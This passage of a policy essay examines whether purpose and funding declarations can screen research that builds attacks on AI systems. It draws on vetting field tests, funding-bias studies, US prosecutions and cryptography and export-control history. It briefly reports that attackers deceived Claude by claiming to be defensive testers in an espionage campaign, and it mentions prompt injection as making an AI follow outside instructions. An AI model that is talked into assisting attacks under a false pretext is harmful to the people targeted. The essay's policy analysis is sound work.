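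The firms' indifference to risk matters more here than the overall rate. They treated obviously risky customers much like ordinary ones, although they were more wary of profiles that suggested terrorism. A competent liar would give a reviewer far fewer warning signs than the obviously risky customers did.

Findley and colleagues also calculated that a customer would have to approach, on average, about 11 firms in the first round and 10 in the second to get an offer without identification. A check that stops nine liars out of ten therefore does little if each of them can try ten times, and someone who wants help with an attack tool can try several AI companies.

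Neither test closely resembles research review. DNA sellers and company-formation firms make money by accepting customers, while a research council loses nothing by refusing. An ethics committee also sees a detailed plan instead of a short enquiry. But the firms had the easier task, because they could have asked for a passport or called an employer, whereas no document can prove a motive.

Attackers have lied about their purpose in at least one real attack using AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes spies who told its Claude model that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security firm. The company discovered them through suspicious activity.

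### Ten real alarms and 499 false ones

These tests measured how often checkers miss bad customers. A regulator would also need to know how often checkers wrongly suspect honest customers, especially when almost everyone is honest.

Suppose reviewers receive 10,000 forms in a year, 20 of them from people who secretly plan to misuse the results. Suppose the reviewers flag half of the malicious projects and 5% of the honest ones. These numbers are invented, and no one is known to have measured the real ones, but they are more favorable to the reviewers than the two field tests justify.

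The reviewers flag 10 of the 20 malicious projects. They also flag 5% of the 9,980 honest ones, which is 499. Of the 509 flags, 10 are right, or about 2%. The general formula is

share of flags that are right = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the proportion of projects that are malicious (0.002), s is the chance that reviewers flag a malicious project (0.5), and f is the chance that they flag an honest one (0.05). The result is low because honest projects are so much more numerous that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

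The form is still of some use, because a flagged project has about a 2% chance of being malicious, compared with 0.2% for a project picked at random. Whether that is good enough depends on what a flag leads to. If it leads to a half-day conversation, reviewers spend about 255 working days in total, and might learn something useful about the honest projects too. If it delays a project by two months, honest teams lose about 83 years of research time in total. If it leads to a ban, about 98% of the banned projects will be honest. In all three cases, the other ten malicious projects go ahead with a reviewer's approval.

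Liars have good reason to learn to write convincing answers, and the analysis so far assumes they won't. They can copy the benefits that honest researchers claim in published papers, or have an AI model write a convincing paragraph in seconds. If reviewers cannot tell these statements from honest ones, they will flag malicious projects at the same 5% rate as all the others.

| Situation | Malicious projects flagged | Honest projects flagged | Flags that are right |
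|---|---|---|---|
| Liars write suspicious answers | 10 of 20 | 499 of 9,980 | 2% |
| Liars improve, and reviewers flag a tenth of them | 2 of 20 | 499 of 9,980 | 0.4% |
| Liars copy honest answers | 1 of 20 | 499 of 9,980 | 0.2% |
| Liars copy honest answers, and reviewers flag twice as many projects | 2 of 20 | 998 of 9,980 | 0.2% |

In the last two rows, the reviewers do no better than if they had picked projects at random. Being stricter doesn't help, because they catch one more liar but raise 499 more false alarms.

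Screening researchers by their stated purpose could work worse than chance. Honest researchers sometimes admit that their work is dangerous, as the more thoughtful ones did in the papers that Lent and colleagues read, but a liar would leave that out. If reviewers flagged the frank statements, the flagged projects would be safer on average than the approved ones, and honest researchers would soon learn to be less frank.

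A regulator could make its flags more accurate by asking fewer people. Suppose it first looked at what each tool can do and sent the form only to the 400 most dangerous projects, including 16 of the 20 malicious ones. With the original detection rates, reviewers would flag 8 malicious projects and about 19 honest ones, so almost 30% of the flags would be right. If the liars had learned to copy honest answers, the figure would fall to 4%, the same as the proportion of malicious projects in the group. That is still 20 times better than before, but all of the improvement comes from looking at the tools rather than from the purpose statements.

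Reviewers could also ask for evidence that is harder to copy than a written statement of purpose. Anthropic, for example, asks for a tester's accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw before it grants some kinds of access. A liar would have to earn one of these or steal the identity of someone who has. But honest newcomers don't have them either.

The calculation covers only people who already intend harm when they fill in the form, and leaves out anyone who later steals or misuses an honest team's tool.

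### What a lie leaves behind

Supporters of the questions reply, with good reason, that the answers can be useful even if some lies are believed. A regulator can punish someone for a lie discovered later, and investigators can use the form as a starting point.

Punishment for lying works best when the lie is about a fact. If a researcher names one recipient for an attack tool and secretly sends it to another, an email can prove the lie. Proving that someone lied about a purpose is much harder, because purposes are private and can change. When the scientists who reconstructed the 1918 virus revised their stated purpose, nobody could tell from the text alone whether the purpose itself had changed or only the wording.

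A penalty for lying on the form would have most effect on people who are basically honest. A criminal who plans to break into a bank already risks prison, so the penalty adds little, and state-sponsored spies may be beyond the reach of the courts. A university researcher who would rather not mention an awkward recipient has a job and a reputation to lose, and will probably take the penalty seriously. The rule would still have some value, because a careless or evasive researcher can also put a dangerous tool in the wrong hands.

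However, somebody has to check the declarations for lies. When Findley and colleagues wrote in 2022, British law required companies to declare their real owners in a public register but did not require them to prove it. One entry named a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, and another a Mr XXXXXX. These false entries were public, but they did not help anyone find the real owners.

Encouragingly, American firms in the shell-company test did react, according to Sharman, when an enquiry falsely claimed that the US tax authority enforced the ownership rules. This suggests that checkers behave differently when they believe they are being checked. A regulator might therefore get more from auditing a few reviewers each year than from adding questions to the form.

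A record is useful only if it identifies a real person. The buyer in the DNA test used a false name, and a form in that name would not have led investigators to the buyer. If the identity were verified, investigators could use the same form to learn who had the tool, what that person promised to do with it and who else was supposed to receive it. That could save weeks after an attack, even if the stated purpose was entirely false.

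Researchers who fear penalties, though, will write less. A stated purpose like "to improve the security of AI agents" is too vague to prove false. To get answers it can enforce, a regulator has to ask narrow questions, such as who will receive the code and on what date, and let researchers update their answers without penalty when plans change.

A rule that asks researchers their purpose would also need an exception for people who lie for good reasons. Esvelt's team and the shell-company researchers both had to give false accounts of themselves for their tests to work. Testing an AI company's vetting in the same way would mean giving the company a false purpose. Esvelt's team got the FBI's approval first, and a regulator could similarly approve tests in advance.

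In the invented project, the university team says it wants to help developers find and repair failures in AI agents. Thieves could copy that sentence, and a reviewer with nothing else to go on would have to treat both groups alike. The form becomes more useful if it also asks who will see the log of successful attacks before publication. Suppose the team answers "nobody" after agreeing to give the log to the defence contractor six months early. The reviewer will probably believe the answer, but anyone who later investigates a leak can find the contract, which proves the answer was false. The thieves would also answer "nobody", but there would be no contract to disprove it.

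## What does a funder's name reveal, and what does disclosing it cost?

An investigator can use payment records to disprove a false answer about a funder, but a reviewer also has to decide what a true answer means. A funder's name might indicate that the findings are biased, that the funder controls what happens to them, or that a hostile or military user will get them.

There is good evidence that a funder's name can indicate bias in the research, though the best of it comes from medicine. The name doesn't show how much control the funder has over the work, because that depends on the contract. When the US government used funding declarations to look for hostile links, it caught some researchers who had concealed them, but it also put an innocent scientist on trial.

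### Does money bias the findings?

In its journal guidance, the Association for Information Systems (AIS, 2026) defines a conflict of interest in research as an influence that competes with objective reporting. It distinguishes actual conflicts, which affect the researcher, from perceived ones, which observers suspect. A funder's name is enough to create a perceived conflict. Finding out whether funders affect results requires comparing many studies.

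Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), although the reviewers rated the evidence for this as low quality.

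If half of independently funded studies favoured the product, about 64 in every 100 sponsored studies would favour it. If the two groups were otherwise alike, sponsorship would account for about 14 of those 64 results, but a reader who knew only the funder's name couldn't tell which 14.

Sponsored studies were about as good as the others on most points and better at blinding (hiding who receives which treatment), so the usual signs of a badly run study did not explain the difference. But their conclusions matched their own results less often. TranspariMED (2017), which campaigns for transparency in medical research, lists other ways to bias a study that the review described, including framing the questions and selectively reporting good results. A reader who checks only a paper's methods would probably miss these, so the funder's name adds useful information.

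No known study makes the same comparison for attack research, where the bias could go in either direction. An AI company would like its own model to look safe, but a firm that sells red-teaming benefits from alarming results.

### Technology money in universities

The closest evidence for AI is a count of financial ties, which doesn't measure bias. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) searched for awards and grants that 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had received from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

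Of the 149 professors whose funding was known, 77 (52%) had received money directly from at least one of the companies. There wasn't enough information about another 118. Among the professors with known funding who had published on AI ethics, the share was 19 of 33. Counting past jobs and support during their studies raised it to 32 of 33.

A compulsory declaration would supply the information missing from the 118. But if almost everyone in a field has some tie to the industry, a reviewer can't use those ties to choose which projects to examine. The reviewer would have to ask about something narrower, such as money from the company whose model the researchers are testing.

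Abdalla and Abdalla do not show that the money changed anyone's findings, and say they cannot prove the companies intended to influence academics. They also warn that results from four elite universities may not apply elsewhere. Their argument relies on a comparison with the tobacco industry, whose methods became public through lawsuits.

The tobacco companies' research council funded many reputable scientists, but spent most of its money on work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. Lawyers often made the funding decisions, and they refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. A reader of one of the resulting papers on basic cancer science might have found nothing wrong with it, because the bias lay in what the council declined to fund. A regulator would have to examine a funder's whole list of grants to notice that bias.

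Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure only reveals that a problem exists. They would prefer to end or severely limit financial relationships between companies and academics. But they concede that critical research is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to their systems, so researchers who want to do it have to accept a conflict of interest. Researchers who study attacks have more freedom if they can download the model, but not if they need one that a company hasn't released.

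### The contract behind the name

In the invented project, a reviewer who saw only the funders' names would not learn about the AI company's veto or the defence contractor's early copy of the log. The same company could have given an unrestricted grant and asked for nothing in return.

Contracts settle who owns the code, who sees the results first and who can delay a paper. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) describe what an agreement should cover when outside evaluators work inside an AI company. The agreement's security terms could include confidentiality, a ban on taking copies off the premises, and rules on who keeps the evaluators' notes. They warn that a company with too much control over access, notes or records could undermine the evaluators' independence. Each of these terms can also have a good security reason, especially when the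 notes describe unfixed flaws.

Companies can have this control without paying anything. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), leading AI companies largely decide what evaluators test, who does the testing and what becomes public. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give embedded evaluators privileges like those of employees, and by October there were disputes over publishing the findings. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports a lopsided relationship between evaluators and the companies they assess. Like researchers who depend on trusted access, these evaluators may censor themselves, even if they have no funder to name on the form.

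A useful declaration would describe the funder's role. UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* sets out terms for paid assessments, which a reviewer could check against a contract. The fee doesn't depend on favourable findings, and the assessors fix their scoring criteria before they see the system's outputs. The applicant may correct factual errors but doesn't control the ratings.

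Asking researchers what role a funder played doesn't guarantee a good answer. Medical journals commonly require researchers to disclose what the sponsor did in designing, conducting and publishing a study, but often don't enforce the rule, as TranspariMED reports, citing the Cochrane review.

Kalkar and colleagues would go further and stop companies from choosing their evaluators. Companies would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and an independent administrator would select and pay the evaluators. They compare the present arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the rating it wanted could go to another agency. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the companies start a common fund themselves, through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

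A pooled fund would make each company's name on the form less important. But these proposals are for assessments of a company's product, whereas much attack research begins with a researcher's own idea. Someone at the fund would still have to decide whether to pay for that research.

### Looking for foreign money

The United States has tested on a large scale whether funding declarations can reveal hostile links. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, began questioning universities about scientists who seemed to have undeclared foreign grants or jobs, mostly in China. That year the Justice Department started the China Initiative, officially to fight economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged academics with hiding foreign ties.

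Some scientists did conceal foreign ties. In December 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, of tax offences and of lying to federal authorities about his part in a Chinese recruitment programme. By 2023, according to figures published in *Science*, the NIH had raised concerns about 246 scientists, of whom 103 had lost their jobs. These figures cover both suspected and confirmed breaches of disclosure rules, and don't show how many of the scientists passed on anything harmful. Prosecutors did not charge Lieber with spying.

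Other prosecutions failed. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, of hiding a post at a Beijing university from NASA. After his first trial ended without a verdict, a judge acquitted him in 2021. Prosecutors also charged Gang Chen of MIT over foreign ties he hadn't listed in a grant application to the Energy Department. They dropped the case in January 2022, reportedly after department officials said he had not been required to list them.

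The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022 and acknowledged that it had created a perception of bias. The initiative also affected scientists who had not been accused of anything. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities around that time. Of those who had won federal grants, 45% said they now wanted to avoid applying for them. People with strong feelings may have been more likely to answer, but a share that large still suggests a serious chilling effect.

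Researchers must still make declarations, although the prosecutions have ended. A law from January 2021 requires applicants for federal research money to list their current and pending support. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also requires them to certify that they do not belong to a "malign foreign talent recruitment program". In January 2026 the NIH moved to the common federal forms for these declarations.

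Unlike NeurIPS, a federal agency would require the hypothetical team to list its applications to the defence contractor and the AI company while they were still pending.

For attack research, the main lesson of these cases is that the form must clearly define what researchers have to disclose. Chen and the prosecutors disagreed about what a form covered, which led to criminal charges. Reviewers can use a declaration to catch a researcher who hides a foreign salary, but a competent intelligence service could pay through a charity or consultancy with a harmless name. The researcher could then answer truthfully, and the reviewer still wouldn't learn who the real funder was.

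### What two voluntary disclosures show

Researchers can disclose much more than a list of names. Under the conflict-of-interest policy of the research institute RAND, Gekker and colleagues disclosed in their agenda for AI security that researchers at Irregular, a red-teaming company, helped design the interviews and workshop that produced the agenda's priorities. They also disclosed that a co-founder of Watertight AI, a start-up that makes tools for monitoring AI agents, worked on the paper while at RAND.

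This detail helps a reader see where to look for bias. The agenda ranked specifications for the best AI red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness, which suits Irregular, so a reader knows to check that ranking. The ranking may still be right, since the experts who gave it also came from government and other organisations.

RAND also told its reviewers how to use the disclosure. They had to judge whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could have favoured the conflicted researchers, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The reviewers declared their own interests too. A regulator could copy this procedure, but a full peer review is expensive, and RAND's took place after the research was finished.

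The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, has tried to write a common standard for outside tests of AI models. The forum published its standard, AEF-1, on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Kalkar and colleagues also cite its rule that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it.

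AEF-1 allows some industry funding. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, written to be consistent with the standard, allows funding from AI developers and their employees. It forbids any funding that would give the funder editorial control or rule out an area of research. A later open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), says that organisations working inside AI companies should not be owned or governed by those companies, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings.

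How much a funding question reveals depends on its wording. In 2025, Transluce received no money from AI developers as organisations, but 32% of its revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6% from that of OpenAI employees, all in unrestricted donations. If a form had asked only about corporate funders, Transluce could truthfully have answered "none". Under its voluntary disclosure policy, it reported these percentages without naming any donors.

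Critics think the standard is too weak. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections between the forum's members, AI companies and the charities that fund AI safety work. The head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. The follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), argues that AEF-1 does not cover recent jobs or pending job offers, and that it lets an evaluator's donors keep their stakes in AI companies secret.

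To illustrate the last point, Bak-Coleman invents a father who considers investing in his children's AI company while his charity funds an evaluator that one of the children set up. Someone who read the charity's name would not learn about the investment. To disclose it, researchers would have to report what their funders own, which many don't know and have no right to demand. Bak-Coleman's evidence concerns ties and loopholes, so like Abdalla and Abdalla's, it shows a risk of bias but not that any evaluation was wrong.

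### Donors with reasons to hide

A donor may want to stay anonymous out of modesty or to avoid requests for money. Others fear retaliation, and American courts have taken that fear seriously since the civil rights era. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the membership lists of the NAACP, which campaigned for the rights of Black Americans, and a state court fined the organisation $100,000 for refusing. Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the demand violated members' freedom of association.

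The Court extended this protection to donors in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), a case closer to this proposal. California required charities to give the state's attorney general the names of their largest donors. The state said it needed the names to investigate fraud and promised to keep them confidential.

California lost six to three. It had accidentally made nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms available on its website. It was collecting donors' names from tens of thousands of charities, but the trial court found no investigation in which having them in advance had helped. The majority held that a state must tailor such a rule narrowly to its purpose, even if most donors don't mind disclosure. California could still ask a particular charity for the names once it had a reason to investigate.

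An American state that made every AI security researcher name their funders could expect a similar challenge. It would have a stronger defence if it asked only about projects with dangerous products and could show how it used the answers. Courts might not treat a research grant like a donation to a charity, since a company that commissions a tool is buying something rather than supporting a cause. The Court has also upheld laws that require disclosure of who pays for election advertising.

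These cases limit what American governments can demand, but they don't stop a conference or an AI company from asking about funders as a condition of publication or access.

### When OpenAI asked its critics

*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) on the non-profit Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Encode had criticised OpenAI's restructuring and supported SB 53, California's law on AI safety disclosures. OpenAI was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk at the time and wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics.

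Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had sided with Musk and that the subpoenas could uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Checking for such conflicts is a recognised reason to ask about a funder. Musk runs a rival AI company, so secret funding from him would have mattered to how people judged Encode's criticism.

Calvin denied any funding from Musk in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. Calvin allowed that a request to Encode about its funders and contacts with Musk might have been in good faith, but objected that OpenAI had also asked for all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53. A sheriff's deputy served the demand. The founder of The Midas Project, another critic of OpenAI, reported a nearly identical subpoena. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports Kwon's reply that using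 a sheriff is standard procedure, and an objection from Joshua Achiam, a member of OpenAI's staff.

Neither group was doing attack research, and their accounts don't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate them. But the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists the subpoenas among the reasons charity and foundation leaders were uneasy about OpenAI in 2026. An attack researcher who embarrasses an AI company could reasonably fear similar questions, and a public register would give the company the funders' names without a subpoena.

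People can also use a funder's name to avoid discussing the findings. Abdalla and Abdalla recount that Google dismissed a watchdog's criticism because Oracle, a competitor, had funded the watchdog. Oracle's funding was a good reason to check the watchdog's work carefully, but it didn't make the criticism false.

### Researchers with no funder

Researchers who work in their spare time may have nothing to declare, but they still have to work out whether a day job at a security firm, free computing credits or a prize for finding a flaw counts as funding. University researchers can ask their grants office, but a lone researcher might need a lawyer. A reviewer might also be suspicious of an expensive-looking project with no funder.

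Requiring researchers to declare their funders would burden people who already have trouble taking part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites surveys that found auditing is concentrated in well-resourced places. Researchers from poorer countries are under-represented, and those who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. No known study has measured how many researchers would stop work if they had to declare their funding.

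A regulator could reduce the burden by requiring disclosure only above a minimum amount. Under the National Quality Forum's *National Institute of Health COI Standard Operating Procedures April 2024* (2024), an interest in a publicly traded company counts as significant if payments over the past 12 months and shares together exceed $5,000. The total includes the holdings of a spouse and dependent children. A similar limit would exempt most hobbyists in attack research, but it would also exempt a criminal who needed only $3,000 worth of help.

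### Publish the names or show them to a reviewer?

The choice between public and confidential disclosure depends on what the regulator is trying to find out.

| Concern | Useful to publish | Better shown in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biased findings | Main funders and their stake in the result | Names of individual donors |
| Control over results | Who can delay, block or see the results early | The full contract |
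| A hostile or military user | Usually little | The original source of the money and the planned recipients |

Readers decide how far to trust a paper, so they need to know about possible bias, but they often don't need every funder's name. Transluce's percentages show how much of its money comes from people with a likely stake in two AI companies, which is more useful than a list of unfamiliar donors would be.

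Readers can't trace a charity's money through three countries to check for a hostile link, and neither can most university ethics boards. Publishing funders' names might help journalists do it, but it would also warn the people under suspicion and expose innocent researchers to rumours about their nationality. Confidential disclosure makes sense if the names go to somebody with the power and staff to investigate. Otherwise the regulator would collect sensitive names it couldn't use, much as California did.

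Confidentiality can also fail. California's forms leaked by accident, and a court can order a reviewer to hand over a file. The safest approach would be to collect few names and delete them once they are no longer needed.

Confidential disclosure also doesn't protect a donor who fears the reviewer. A foundation that pays for attacks on an AI company's model might be content to give its name to a public research council, but it would have good reason to refuse if the reviewer worked for the AI company.

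## What happened when biology, cryptography and export control used such rules?

The United States has tried to control three other kinds of research that can help attackers, namely cryptography, hacking tools and dangerous germs. In each case officials cared most about what the work could do. They used purpose and funding mainly to decide who needed permission and who was exempt. The export rules on hacking tools are the closest precedent for AI attack research, and governments had to rewrite them because security researchers feared they would need a licence to report a flaw.

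### Cryptography: a spy agency reads the proposals

The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign governments' codes and protects American ones. In the 1970s, university researchers began publishing strong codes that anyone could use. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt these codes or learn from them how weak their own were.

The National Security Agency (NSA) first tried to control research funding. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that in 1975 the agency claimed sole authority to fund research on codes and tried to stop grants from the National Science Foundation, which pays for basic research at universities. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for the claim. But in 1977, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a foundation official agreed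 to send proposals on cryptography to the NSA for comment. The foundation kept the final decision and said it would not accept an objection without reasons.

Reading proposals helped the NSA less than it hoped. It approved a grant application from Ron Rivest of MIT, who used the money to develop RSA, the encryption method that came to protect most encrypted internet traffic. According to an internal NSA history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), the proposal's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Nothing suggests that Rivest was hiding anything. The NSA had more expertise and a stronger motive to find danger than almost any ethics committee, but it still didn't see why the most important project in the field mattered.

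By 1980 the NSA was more alert. It told the foundation that publishing the likely results of new proposals by Rivest and Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA, would seriously harm national security, and it invited both researchers to discuss NSA funding instead. Adleman protested, fearing that the NSA would classify the work. The foundation funded both men, but it required Adleman to report any result that might need classifying and to hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials checked it. MIT objected to the wording of this condition, and Rivest's grant arrived in September 1981, 13 months after the NSA's letter about it.

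So the funder mattered a great deal, because the same project might stay open if the foundation paid for it but become secret if the NSA did. The funder didn't matter as evidence of anyone's intentions.

The government could also threaten researchers who had no grant. Its arms export rules treated codes as munitions, and in July 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that papers at its coming conference might violate those rules. The NSA said the employee had acted alone. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented two students' papers for them, because a university lawyer thought Stanford would find it harder to justify paying a student's legal bills than a professor's. Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff wouldn't say. In 1978 an internal Justice Department memorandum concluded that the rules were unconstitutional insofar as they stopped private researchers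 from disclosing their own ideas about codes.

### The voluntary scheme

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted a law to restrict cryptography research but could not get one through Congress. He then asked for talks with universities. A group of nine people, including the NSA's chief lawyer, considered compulsory review and rejected it, partly because its members, none of whom had sought a security clearance for the task, could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

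In 1981 the group proposed an arrangement in which participation and compliance would both be voluntary. Authors would send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The NSA could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain why as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.

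The NSA objected to very few of the papers researchers submitted to it. Wallerstein reports that it had received about 46 by 1982 and thought two had implications for national security. Landau reports in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* that researchers had submitted more than 500 by January 1988. The agency would say only that it had asked for changes in "a small number", and at least one researcher withheld work at its request.

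Pierce called the scheme a failure in 1984, repeating a 1982 book's judgement that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Landau's later figure of 500 submitted papers makes that look premature. But there is no known count of the papers that researchers didn't send, so the 500 might be most of the field's output or only the papers their authors thought harmless. The NSA worried that a single "blockbuster" paper would slip through, and a voluntary scheme could not make an author submit one.

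Inman recalled that the scheme lasted for a decade and then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Wallerstein had already explained that it suited cryptography at the time because the field had a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and produced fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewer also used codes itself and understood them, and few papers caused a problem.

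AI attack research has at most the last of these advantages. The four leading security conferences alone published more than a thousand papers in 2024, although most were not about AI. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute have some of the necessary expertise, but they would probably need far more staff to read everything in time.

The NSA was also a poor judge of the benefits, because it wanted codes that protected companies from competitors but that it could still break. It pressed IBM to weaken a code that was about to become a national standard. An AI company that reviews attacks on its own model has a comparable conflict of interest. Inman has since changed his mind, and told Corrigan-Gibbs that today he would want to know how quickly researchers could get strong codes to the companies that needed them. The harm was also smaller than he had feared, because the new methods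 spread slowly and less foreign traffic was encrypted than the agency had projected.

A stated use can also mislead a reviewer. In 1986 Adi Shamir, RSA's third inventor, and two colleagues applied for an American patent on a way to prove one's identity without revealing any secret information. Their application mentioned potential military applications. Landau explains that this phrase required the Patent Office to send the application to all the defence agencies, and the Army requested a secrecy order that threatened the inventors with prison. But the inventors were Israelis working in Israel, and they had already given talks about the method in Israel, Europe and the United States. The government withdrew the order within two days of hearing from alarmed American scientists and a reporter. Defense Department spokesmen said the Army would never have requested it if its evaluators had known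 where the inventors were from and that they had already presented the method publicly.

### Export control: a rule that caught the defenders

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries on which weapons and dual-use goods should be subject to export controls. In 2013 its members added tools for "intrusion software" to the list. France and Britain had proposed the controls out of concern for human rights, according to joint comments from campaign groups published by EFF (2015). Governments had been buying commercial spyware and using it against dissidents.

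The agreement defined intrusion software by what it does. The software had to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. It also had to either extract or change data, or make a program follow outside instructions. Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software* explains that members controlled the products and technology specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. They did not control the software itself. A spyware firm would therefore need a licence to export its control panel, but a traveller would not need one to carry an infected phone abroad.

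"Technology" in export law includes know-how. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often has to explain how an attacker could exploit it, and that explanation can also teach somebody to write intrusion software. The definition therefore covered researchers as well as spyware firms.

The list doesn't bind anyone in the United States until the government writes it into American rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft in May 2015, and security researchers objected at once. They described cases in which someone who found a flaw in a foreign company's software could not immediately tell the company, as Learn Export Compliance's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* recounts. Export law can also treat a conversation with a foreign colleague inside the United States as an export, which would have been a problem for almost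 any university laboratory.

Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the bureau that the draft rule was overbroad and vague, and that the bureau's published answers to common questions had fixed neither problem. eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research* reports that Cisco, Google, Symantec and FireEye also opposed the rule, and that Cisco warned it would make security worse. These companies had a commercial interest in easier exports, but the academics raised much the same objection.

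The bureau withdrew the draft within about two months. It could have written exceptions into the American rule alone, but researchers in other member countries would still have faced the original wording. The State Department went back to the other members to renegotiate, as Alston & Bird's *Administration to Seek to Renegotiate Controversial Cybersecurity Export Control* reports. Its first attempt failed. In 2017 the members agreed to three changes, which the Bureau of Industry and Security later listed:

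- The controls now cover tools for the "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower phrase meant to describe malicious tools.
- They no longer cover technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident.
- They no longer cover products that only provide basic software updates.

Only the first and third changes describe the tools more precisely. Attackers and defenders need the same know-how, so the negotiators could not find a description that fitted only attackers, and had to exempt an activity instead. That exemption depends partly on purpose, but it is much narrower than one for anyone who claims to be improving security. The American rule counts something as disclosure only if the researcher is dealing with people responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the fix, and is doing so to get it fixed. An investigator can check whom the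 researcher dealt with, for example by looking at who received an email.

### The American exception

The United States finally adopted the controls in October 2021, and they took effect in March 2022. The rule came with a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE, which lets people export many of the controlled items without applying for a licence. An exporter goes through roughly these steps:

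1. Check whether the item is a controlled one, judging by what somebody designed it to do. If it isn't, these controls don't apply.
2. Check the destination and the recipient. ACE covers most countries, but not those under the strictest embargoes. It also excludes many government users in countries that the United States regards as security concerns, and private users in some of them, including China.
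3. Consider how the recipient will use it. An exporter who knows, or has reason to know, that somebody will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission cannot rely on ACE.

The second step has its own exceptions. The regulation, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Section 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, lifts the ban on private users for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. For some items, it also lifts the ban for favoured recipients, such as banks and hospitals.

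ACE is a form of purpose-based oversight, but it depends on the recipient's purpose instead of the researcher's. Exporters decide for themselves whether they qualify, without submitting a written statement of purpose, and are liable if they ignore signs of misuse. A tool's funder matters only if it also receives the tool or the know-how.

The new rule was much less controversial than the 2015 draft. It drew 12 comments, according to Mayer Brown (2022), while the draft had drawn many more. Some people still worried about the definition of vulnerability disclosure. Lawyers also disagreed about how useful the exception was. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* describes it as broad, while DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) warns that it depends so heavily on the facts of each case that it would help with only a narrow subset of exports. A company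 with an export lawyer can work out whether the exception applies, but a researcher working alone may find it easier not to send the file.

No known study has measured whether the controls have kept hacking tools from repressive governments. American export rules also leave a large gap for research because they generally don't cover software or technology that is already public. A team that would need a licence to send its tool to one customer in China can usually post the code online for everybody. The controls can work against spyware firms, which keep their products secret in order to sell them, but they do little about the academic teams that released code or prompts for half of the attack agents in Happe and Cito's audit.

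### Would a tool for attacking AI agents count?

An AI agent that breaks into ordinary computers could well fall under export controls if it was designed to deliver or command intrusion software. Attacks on AI models fit the controls less well. Prompt injection makes a system follow outside instructions, which is very close to the definition of intrusion software, but the attacker may only have written a sentence on a web page. A regulator would have to decide whether that sentence counts as software, and there is no known ruling on this question.

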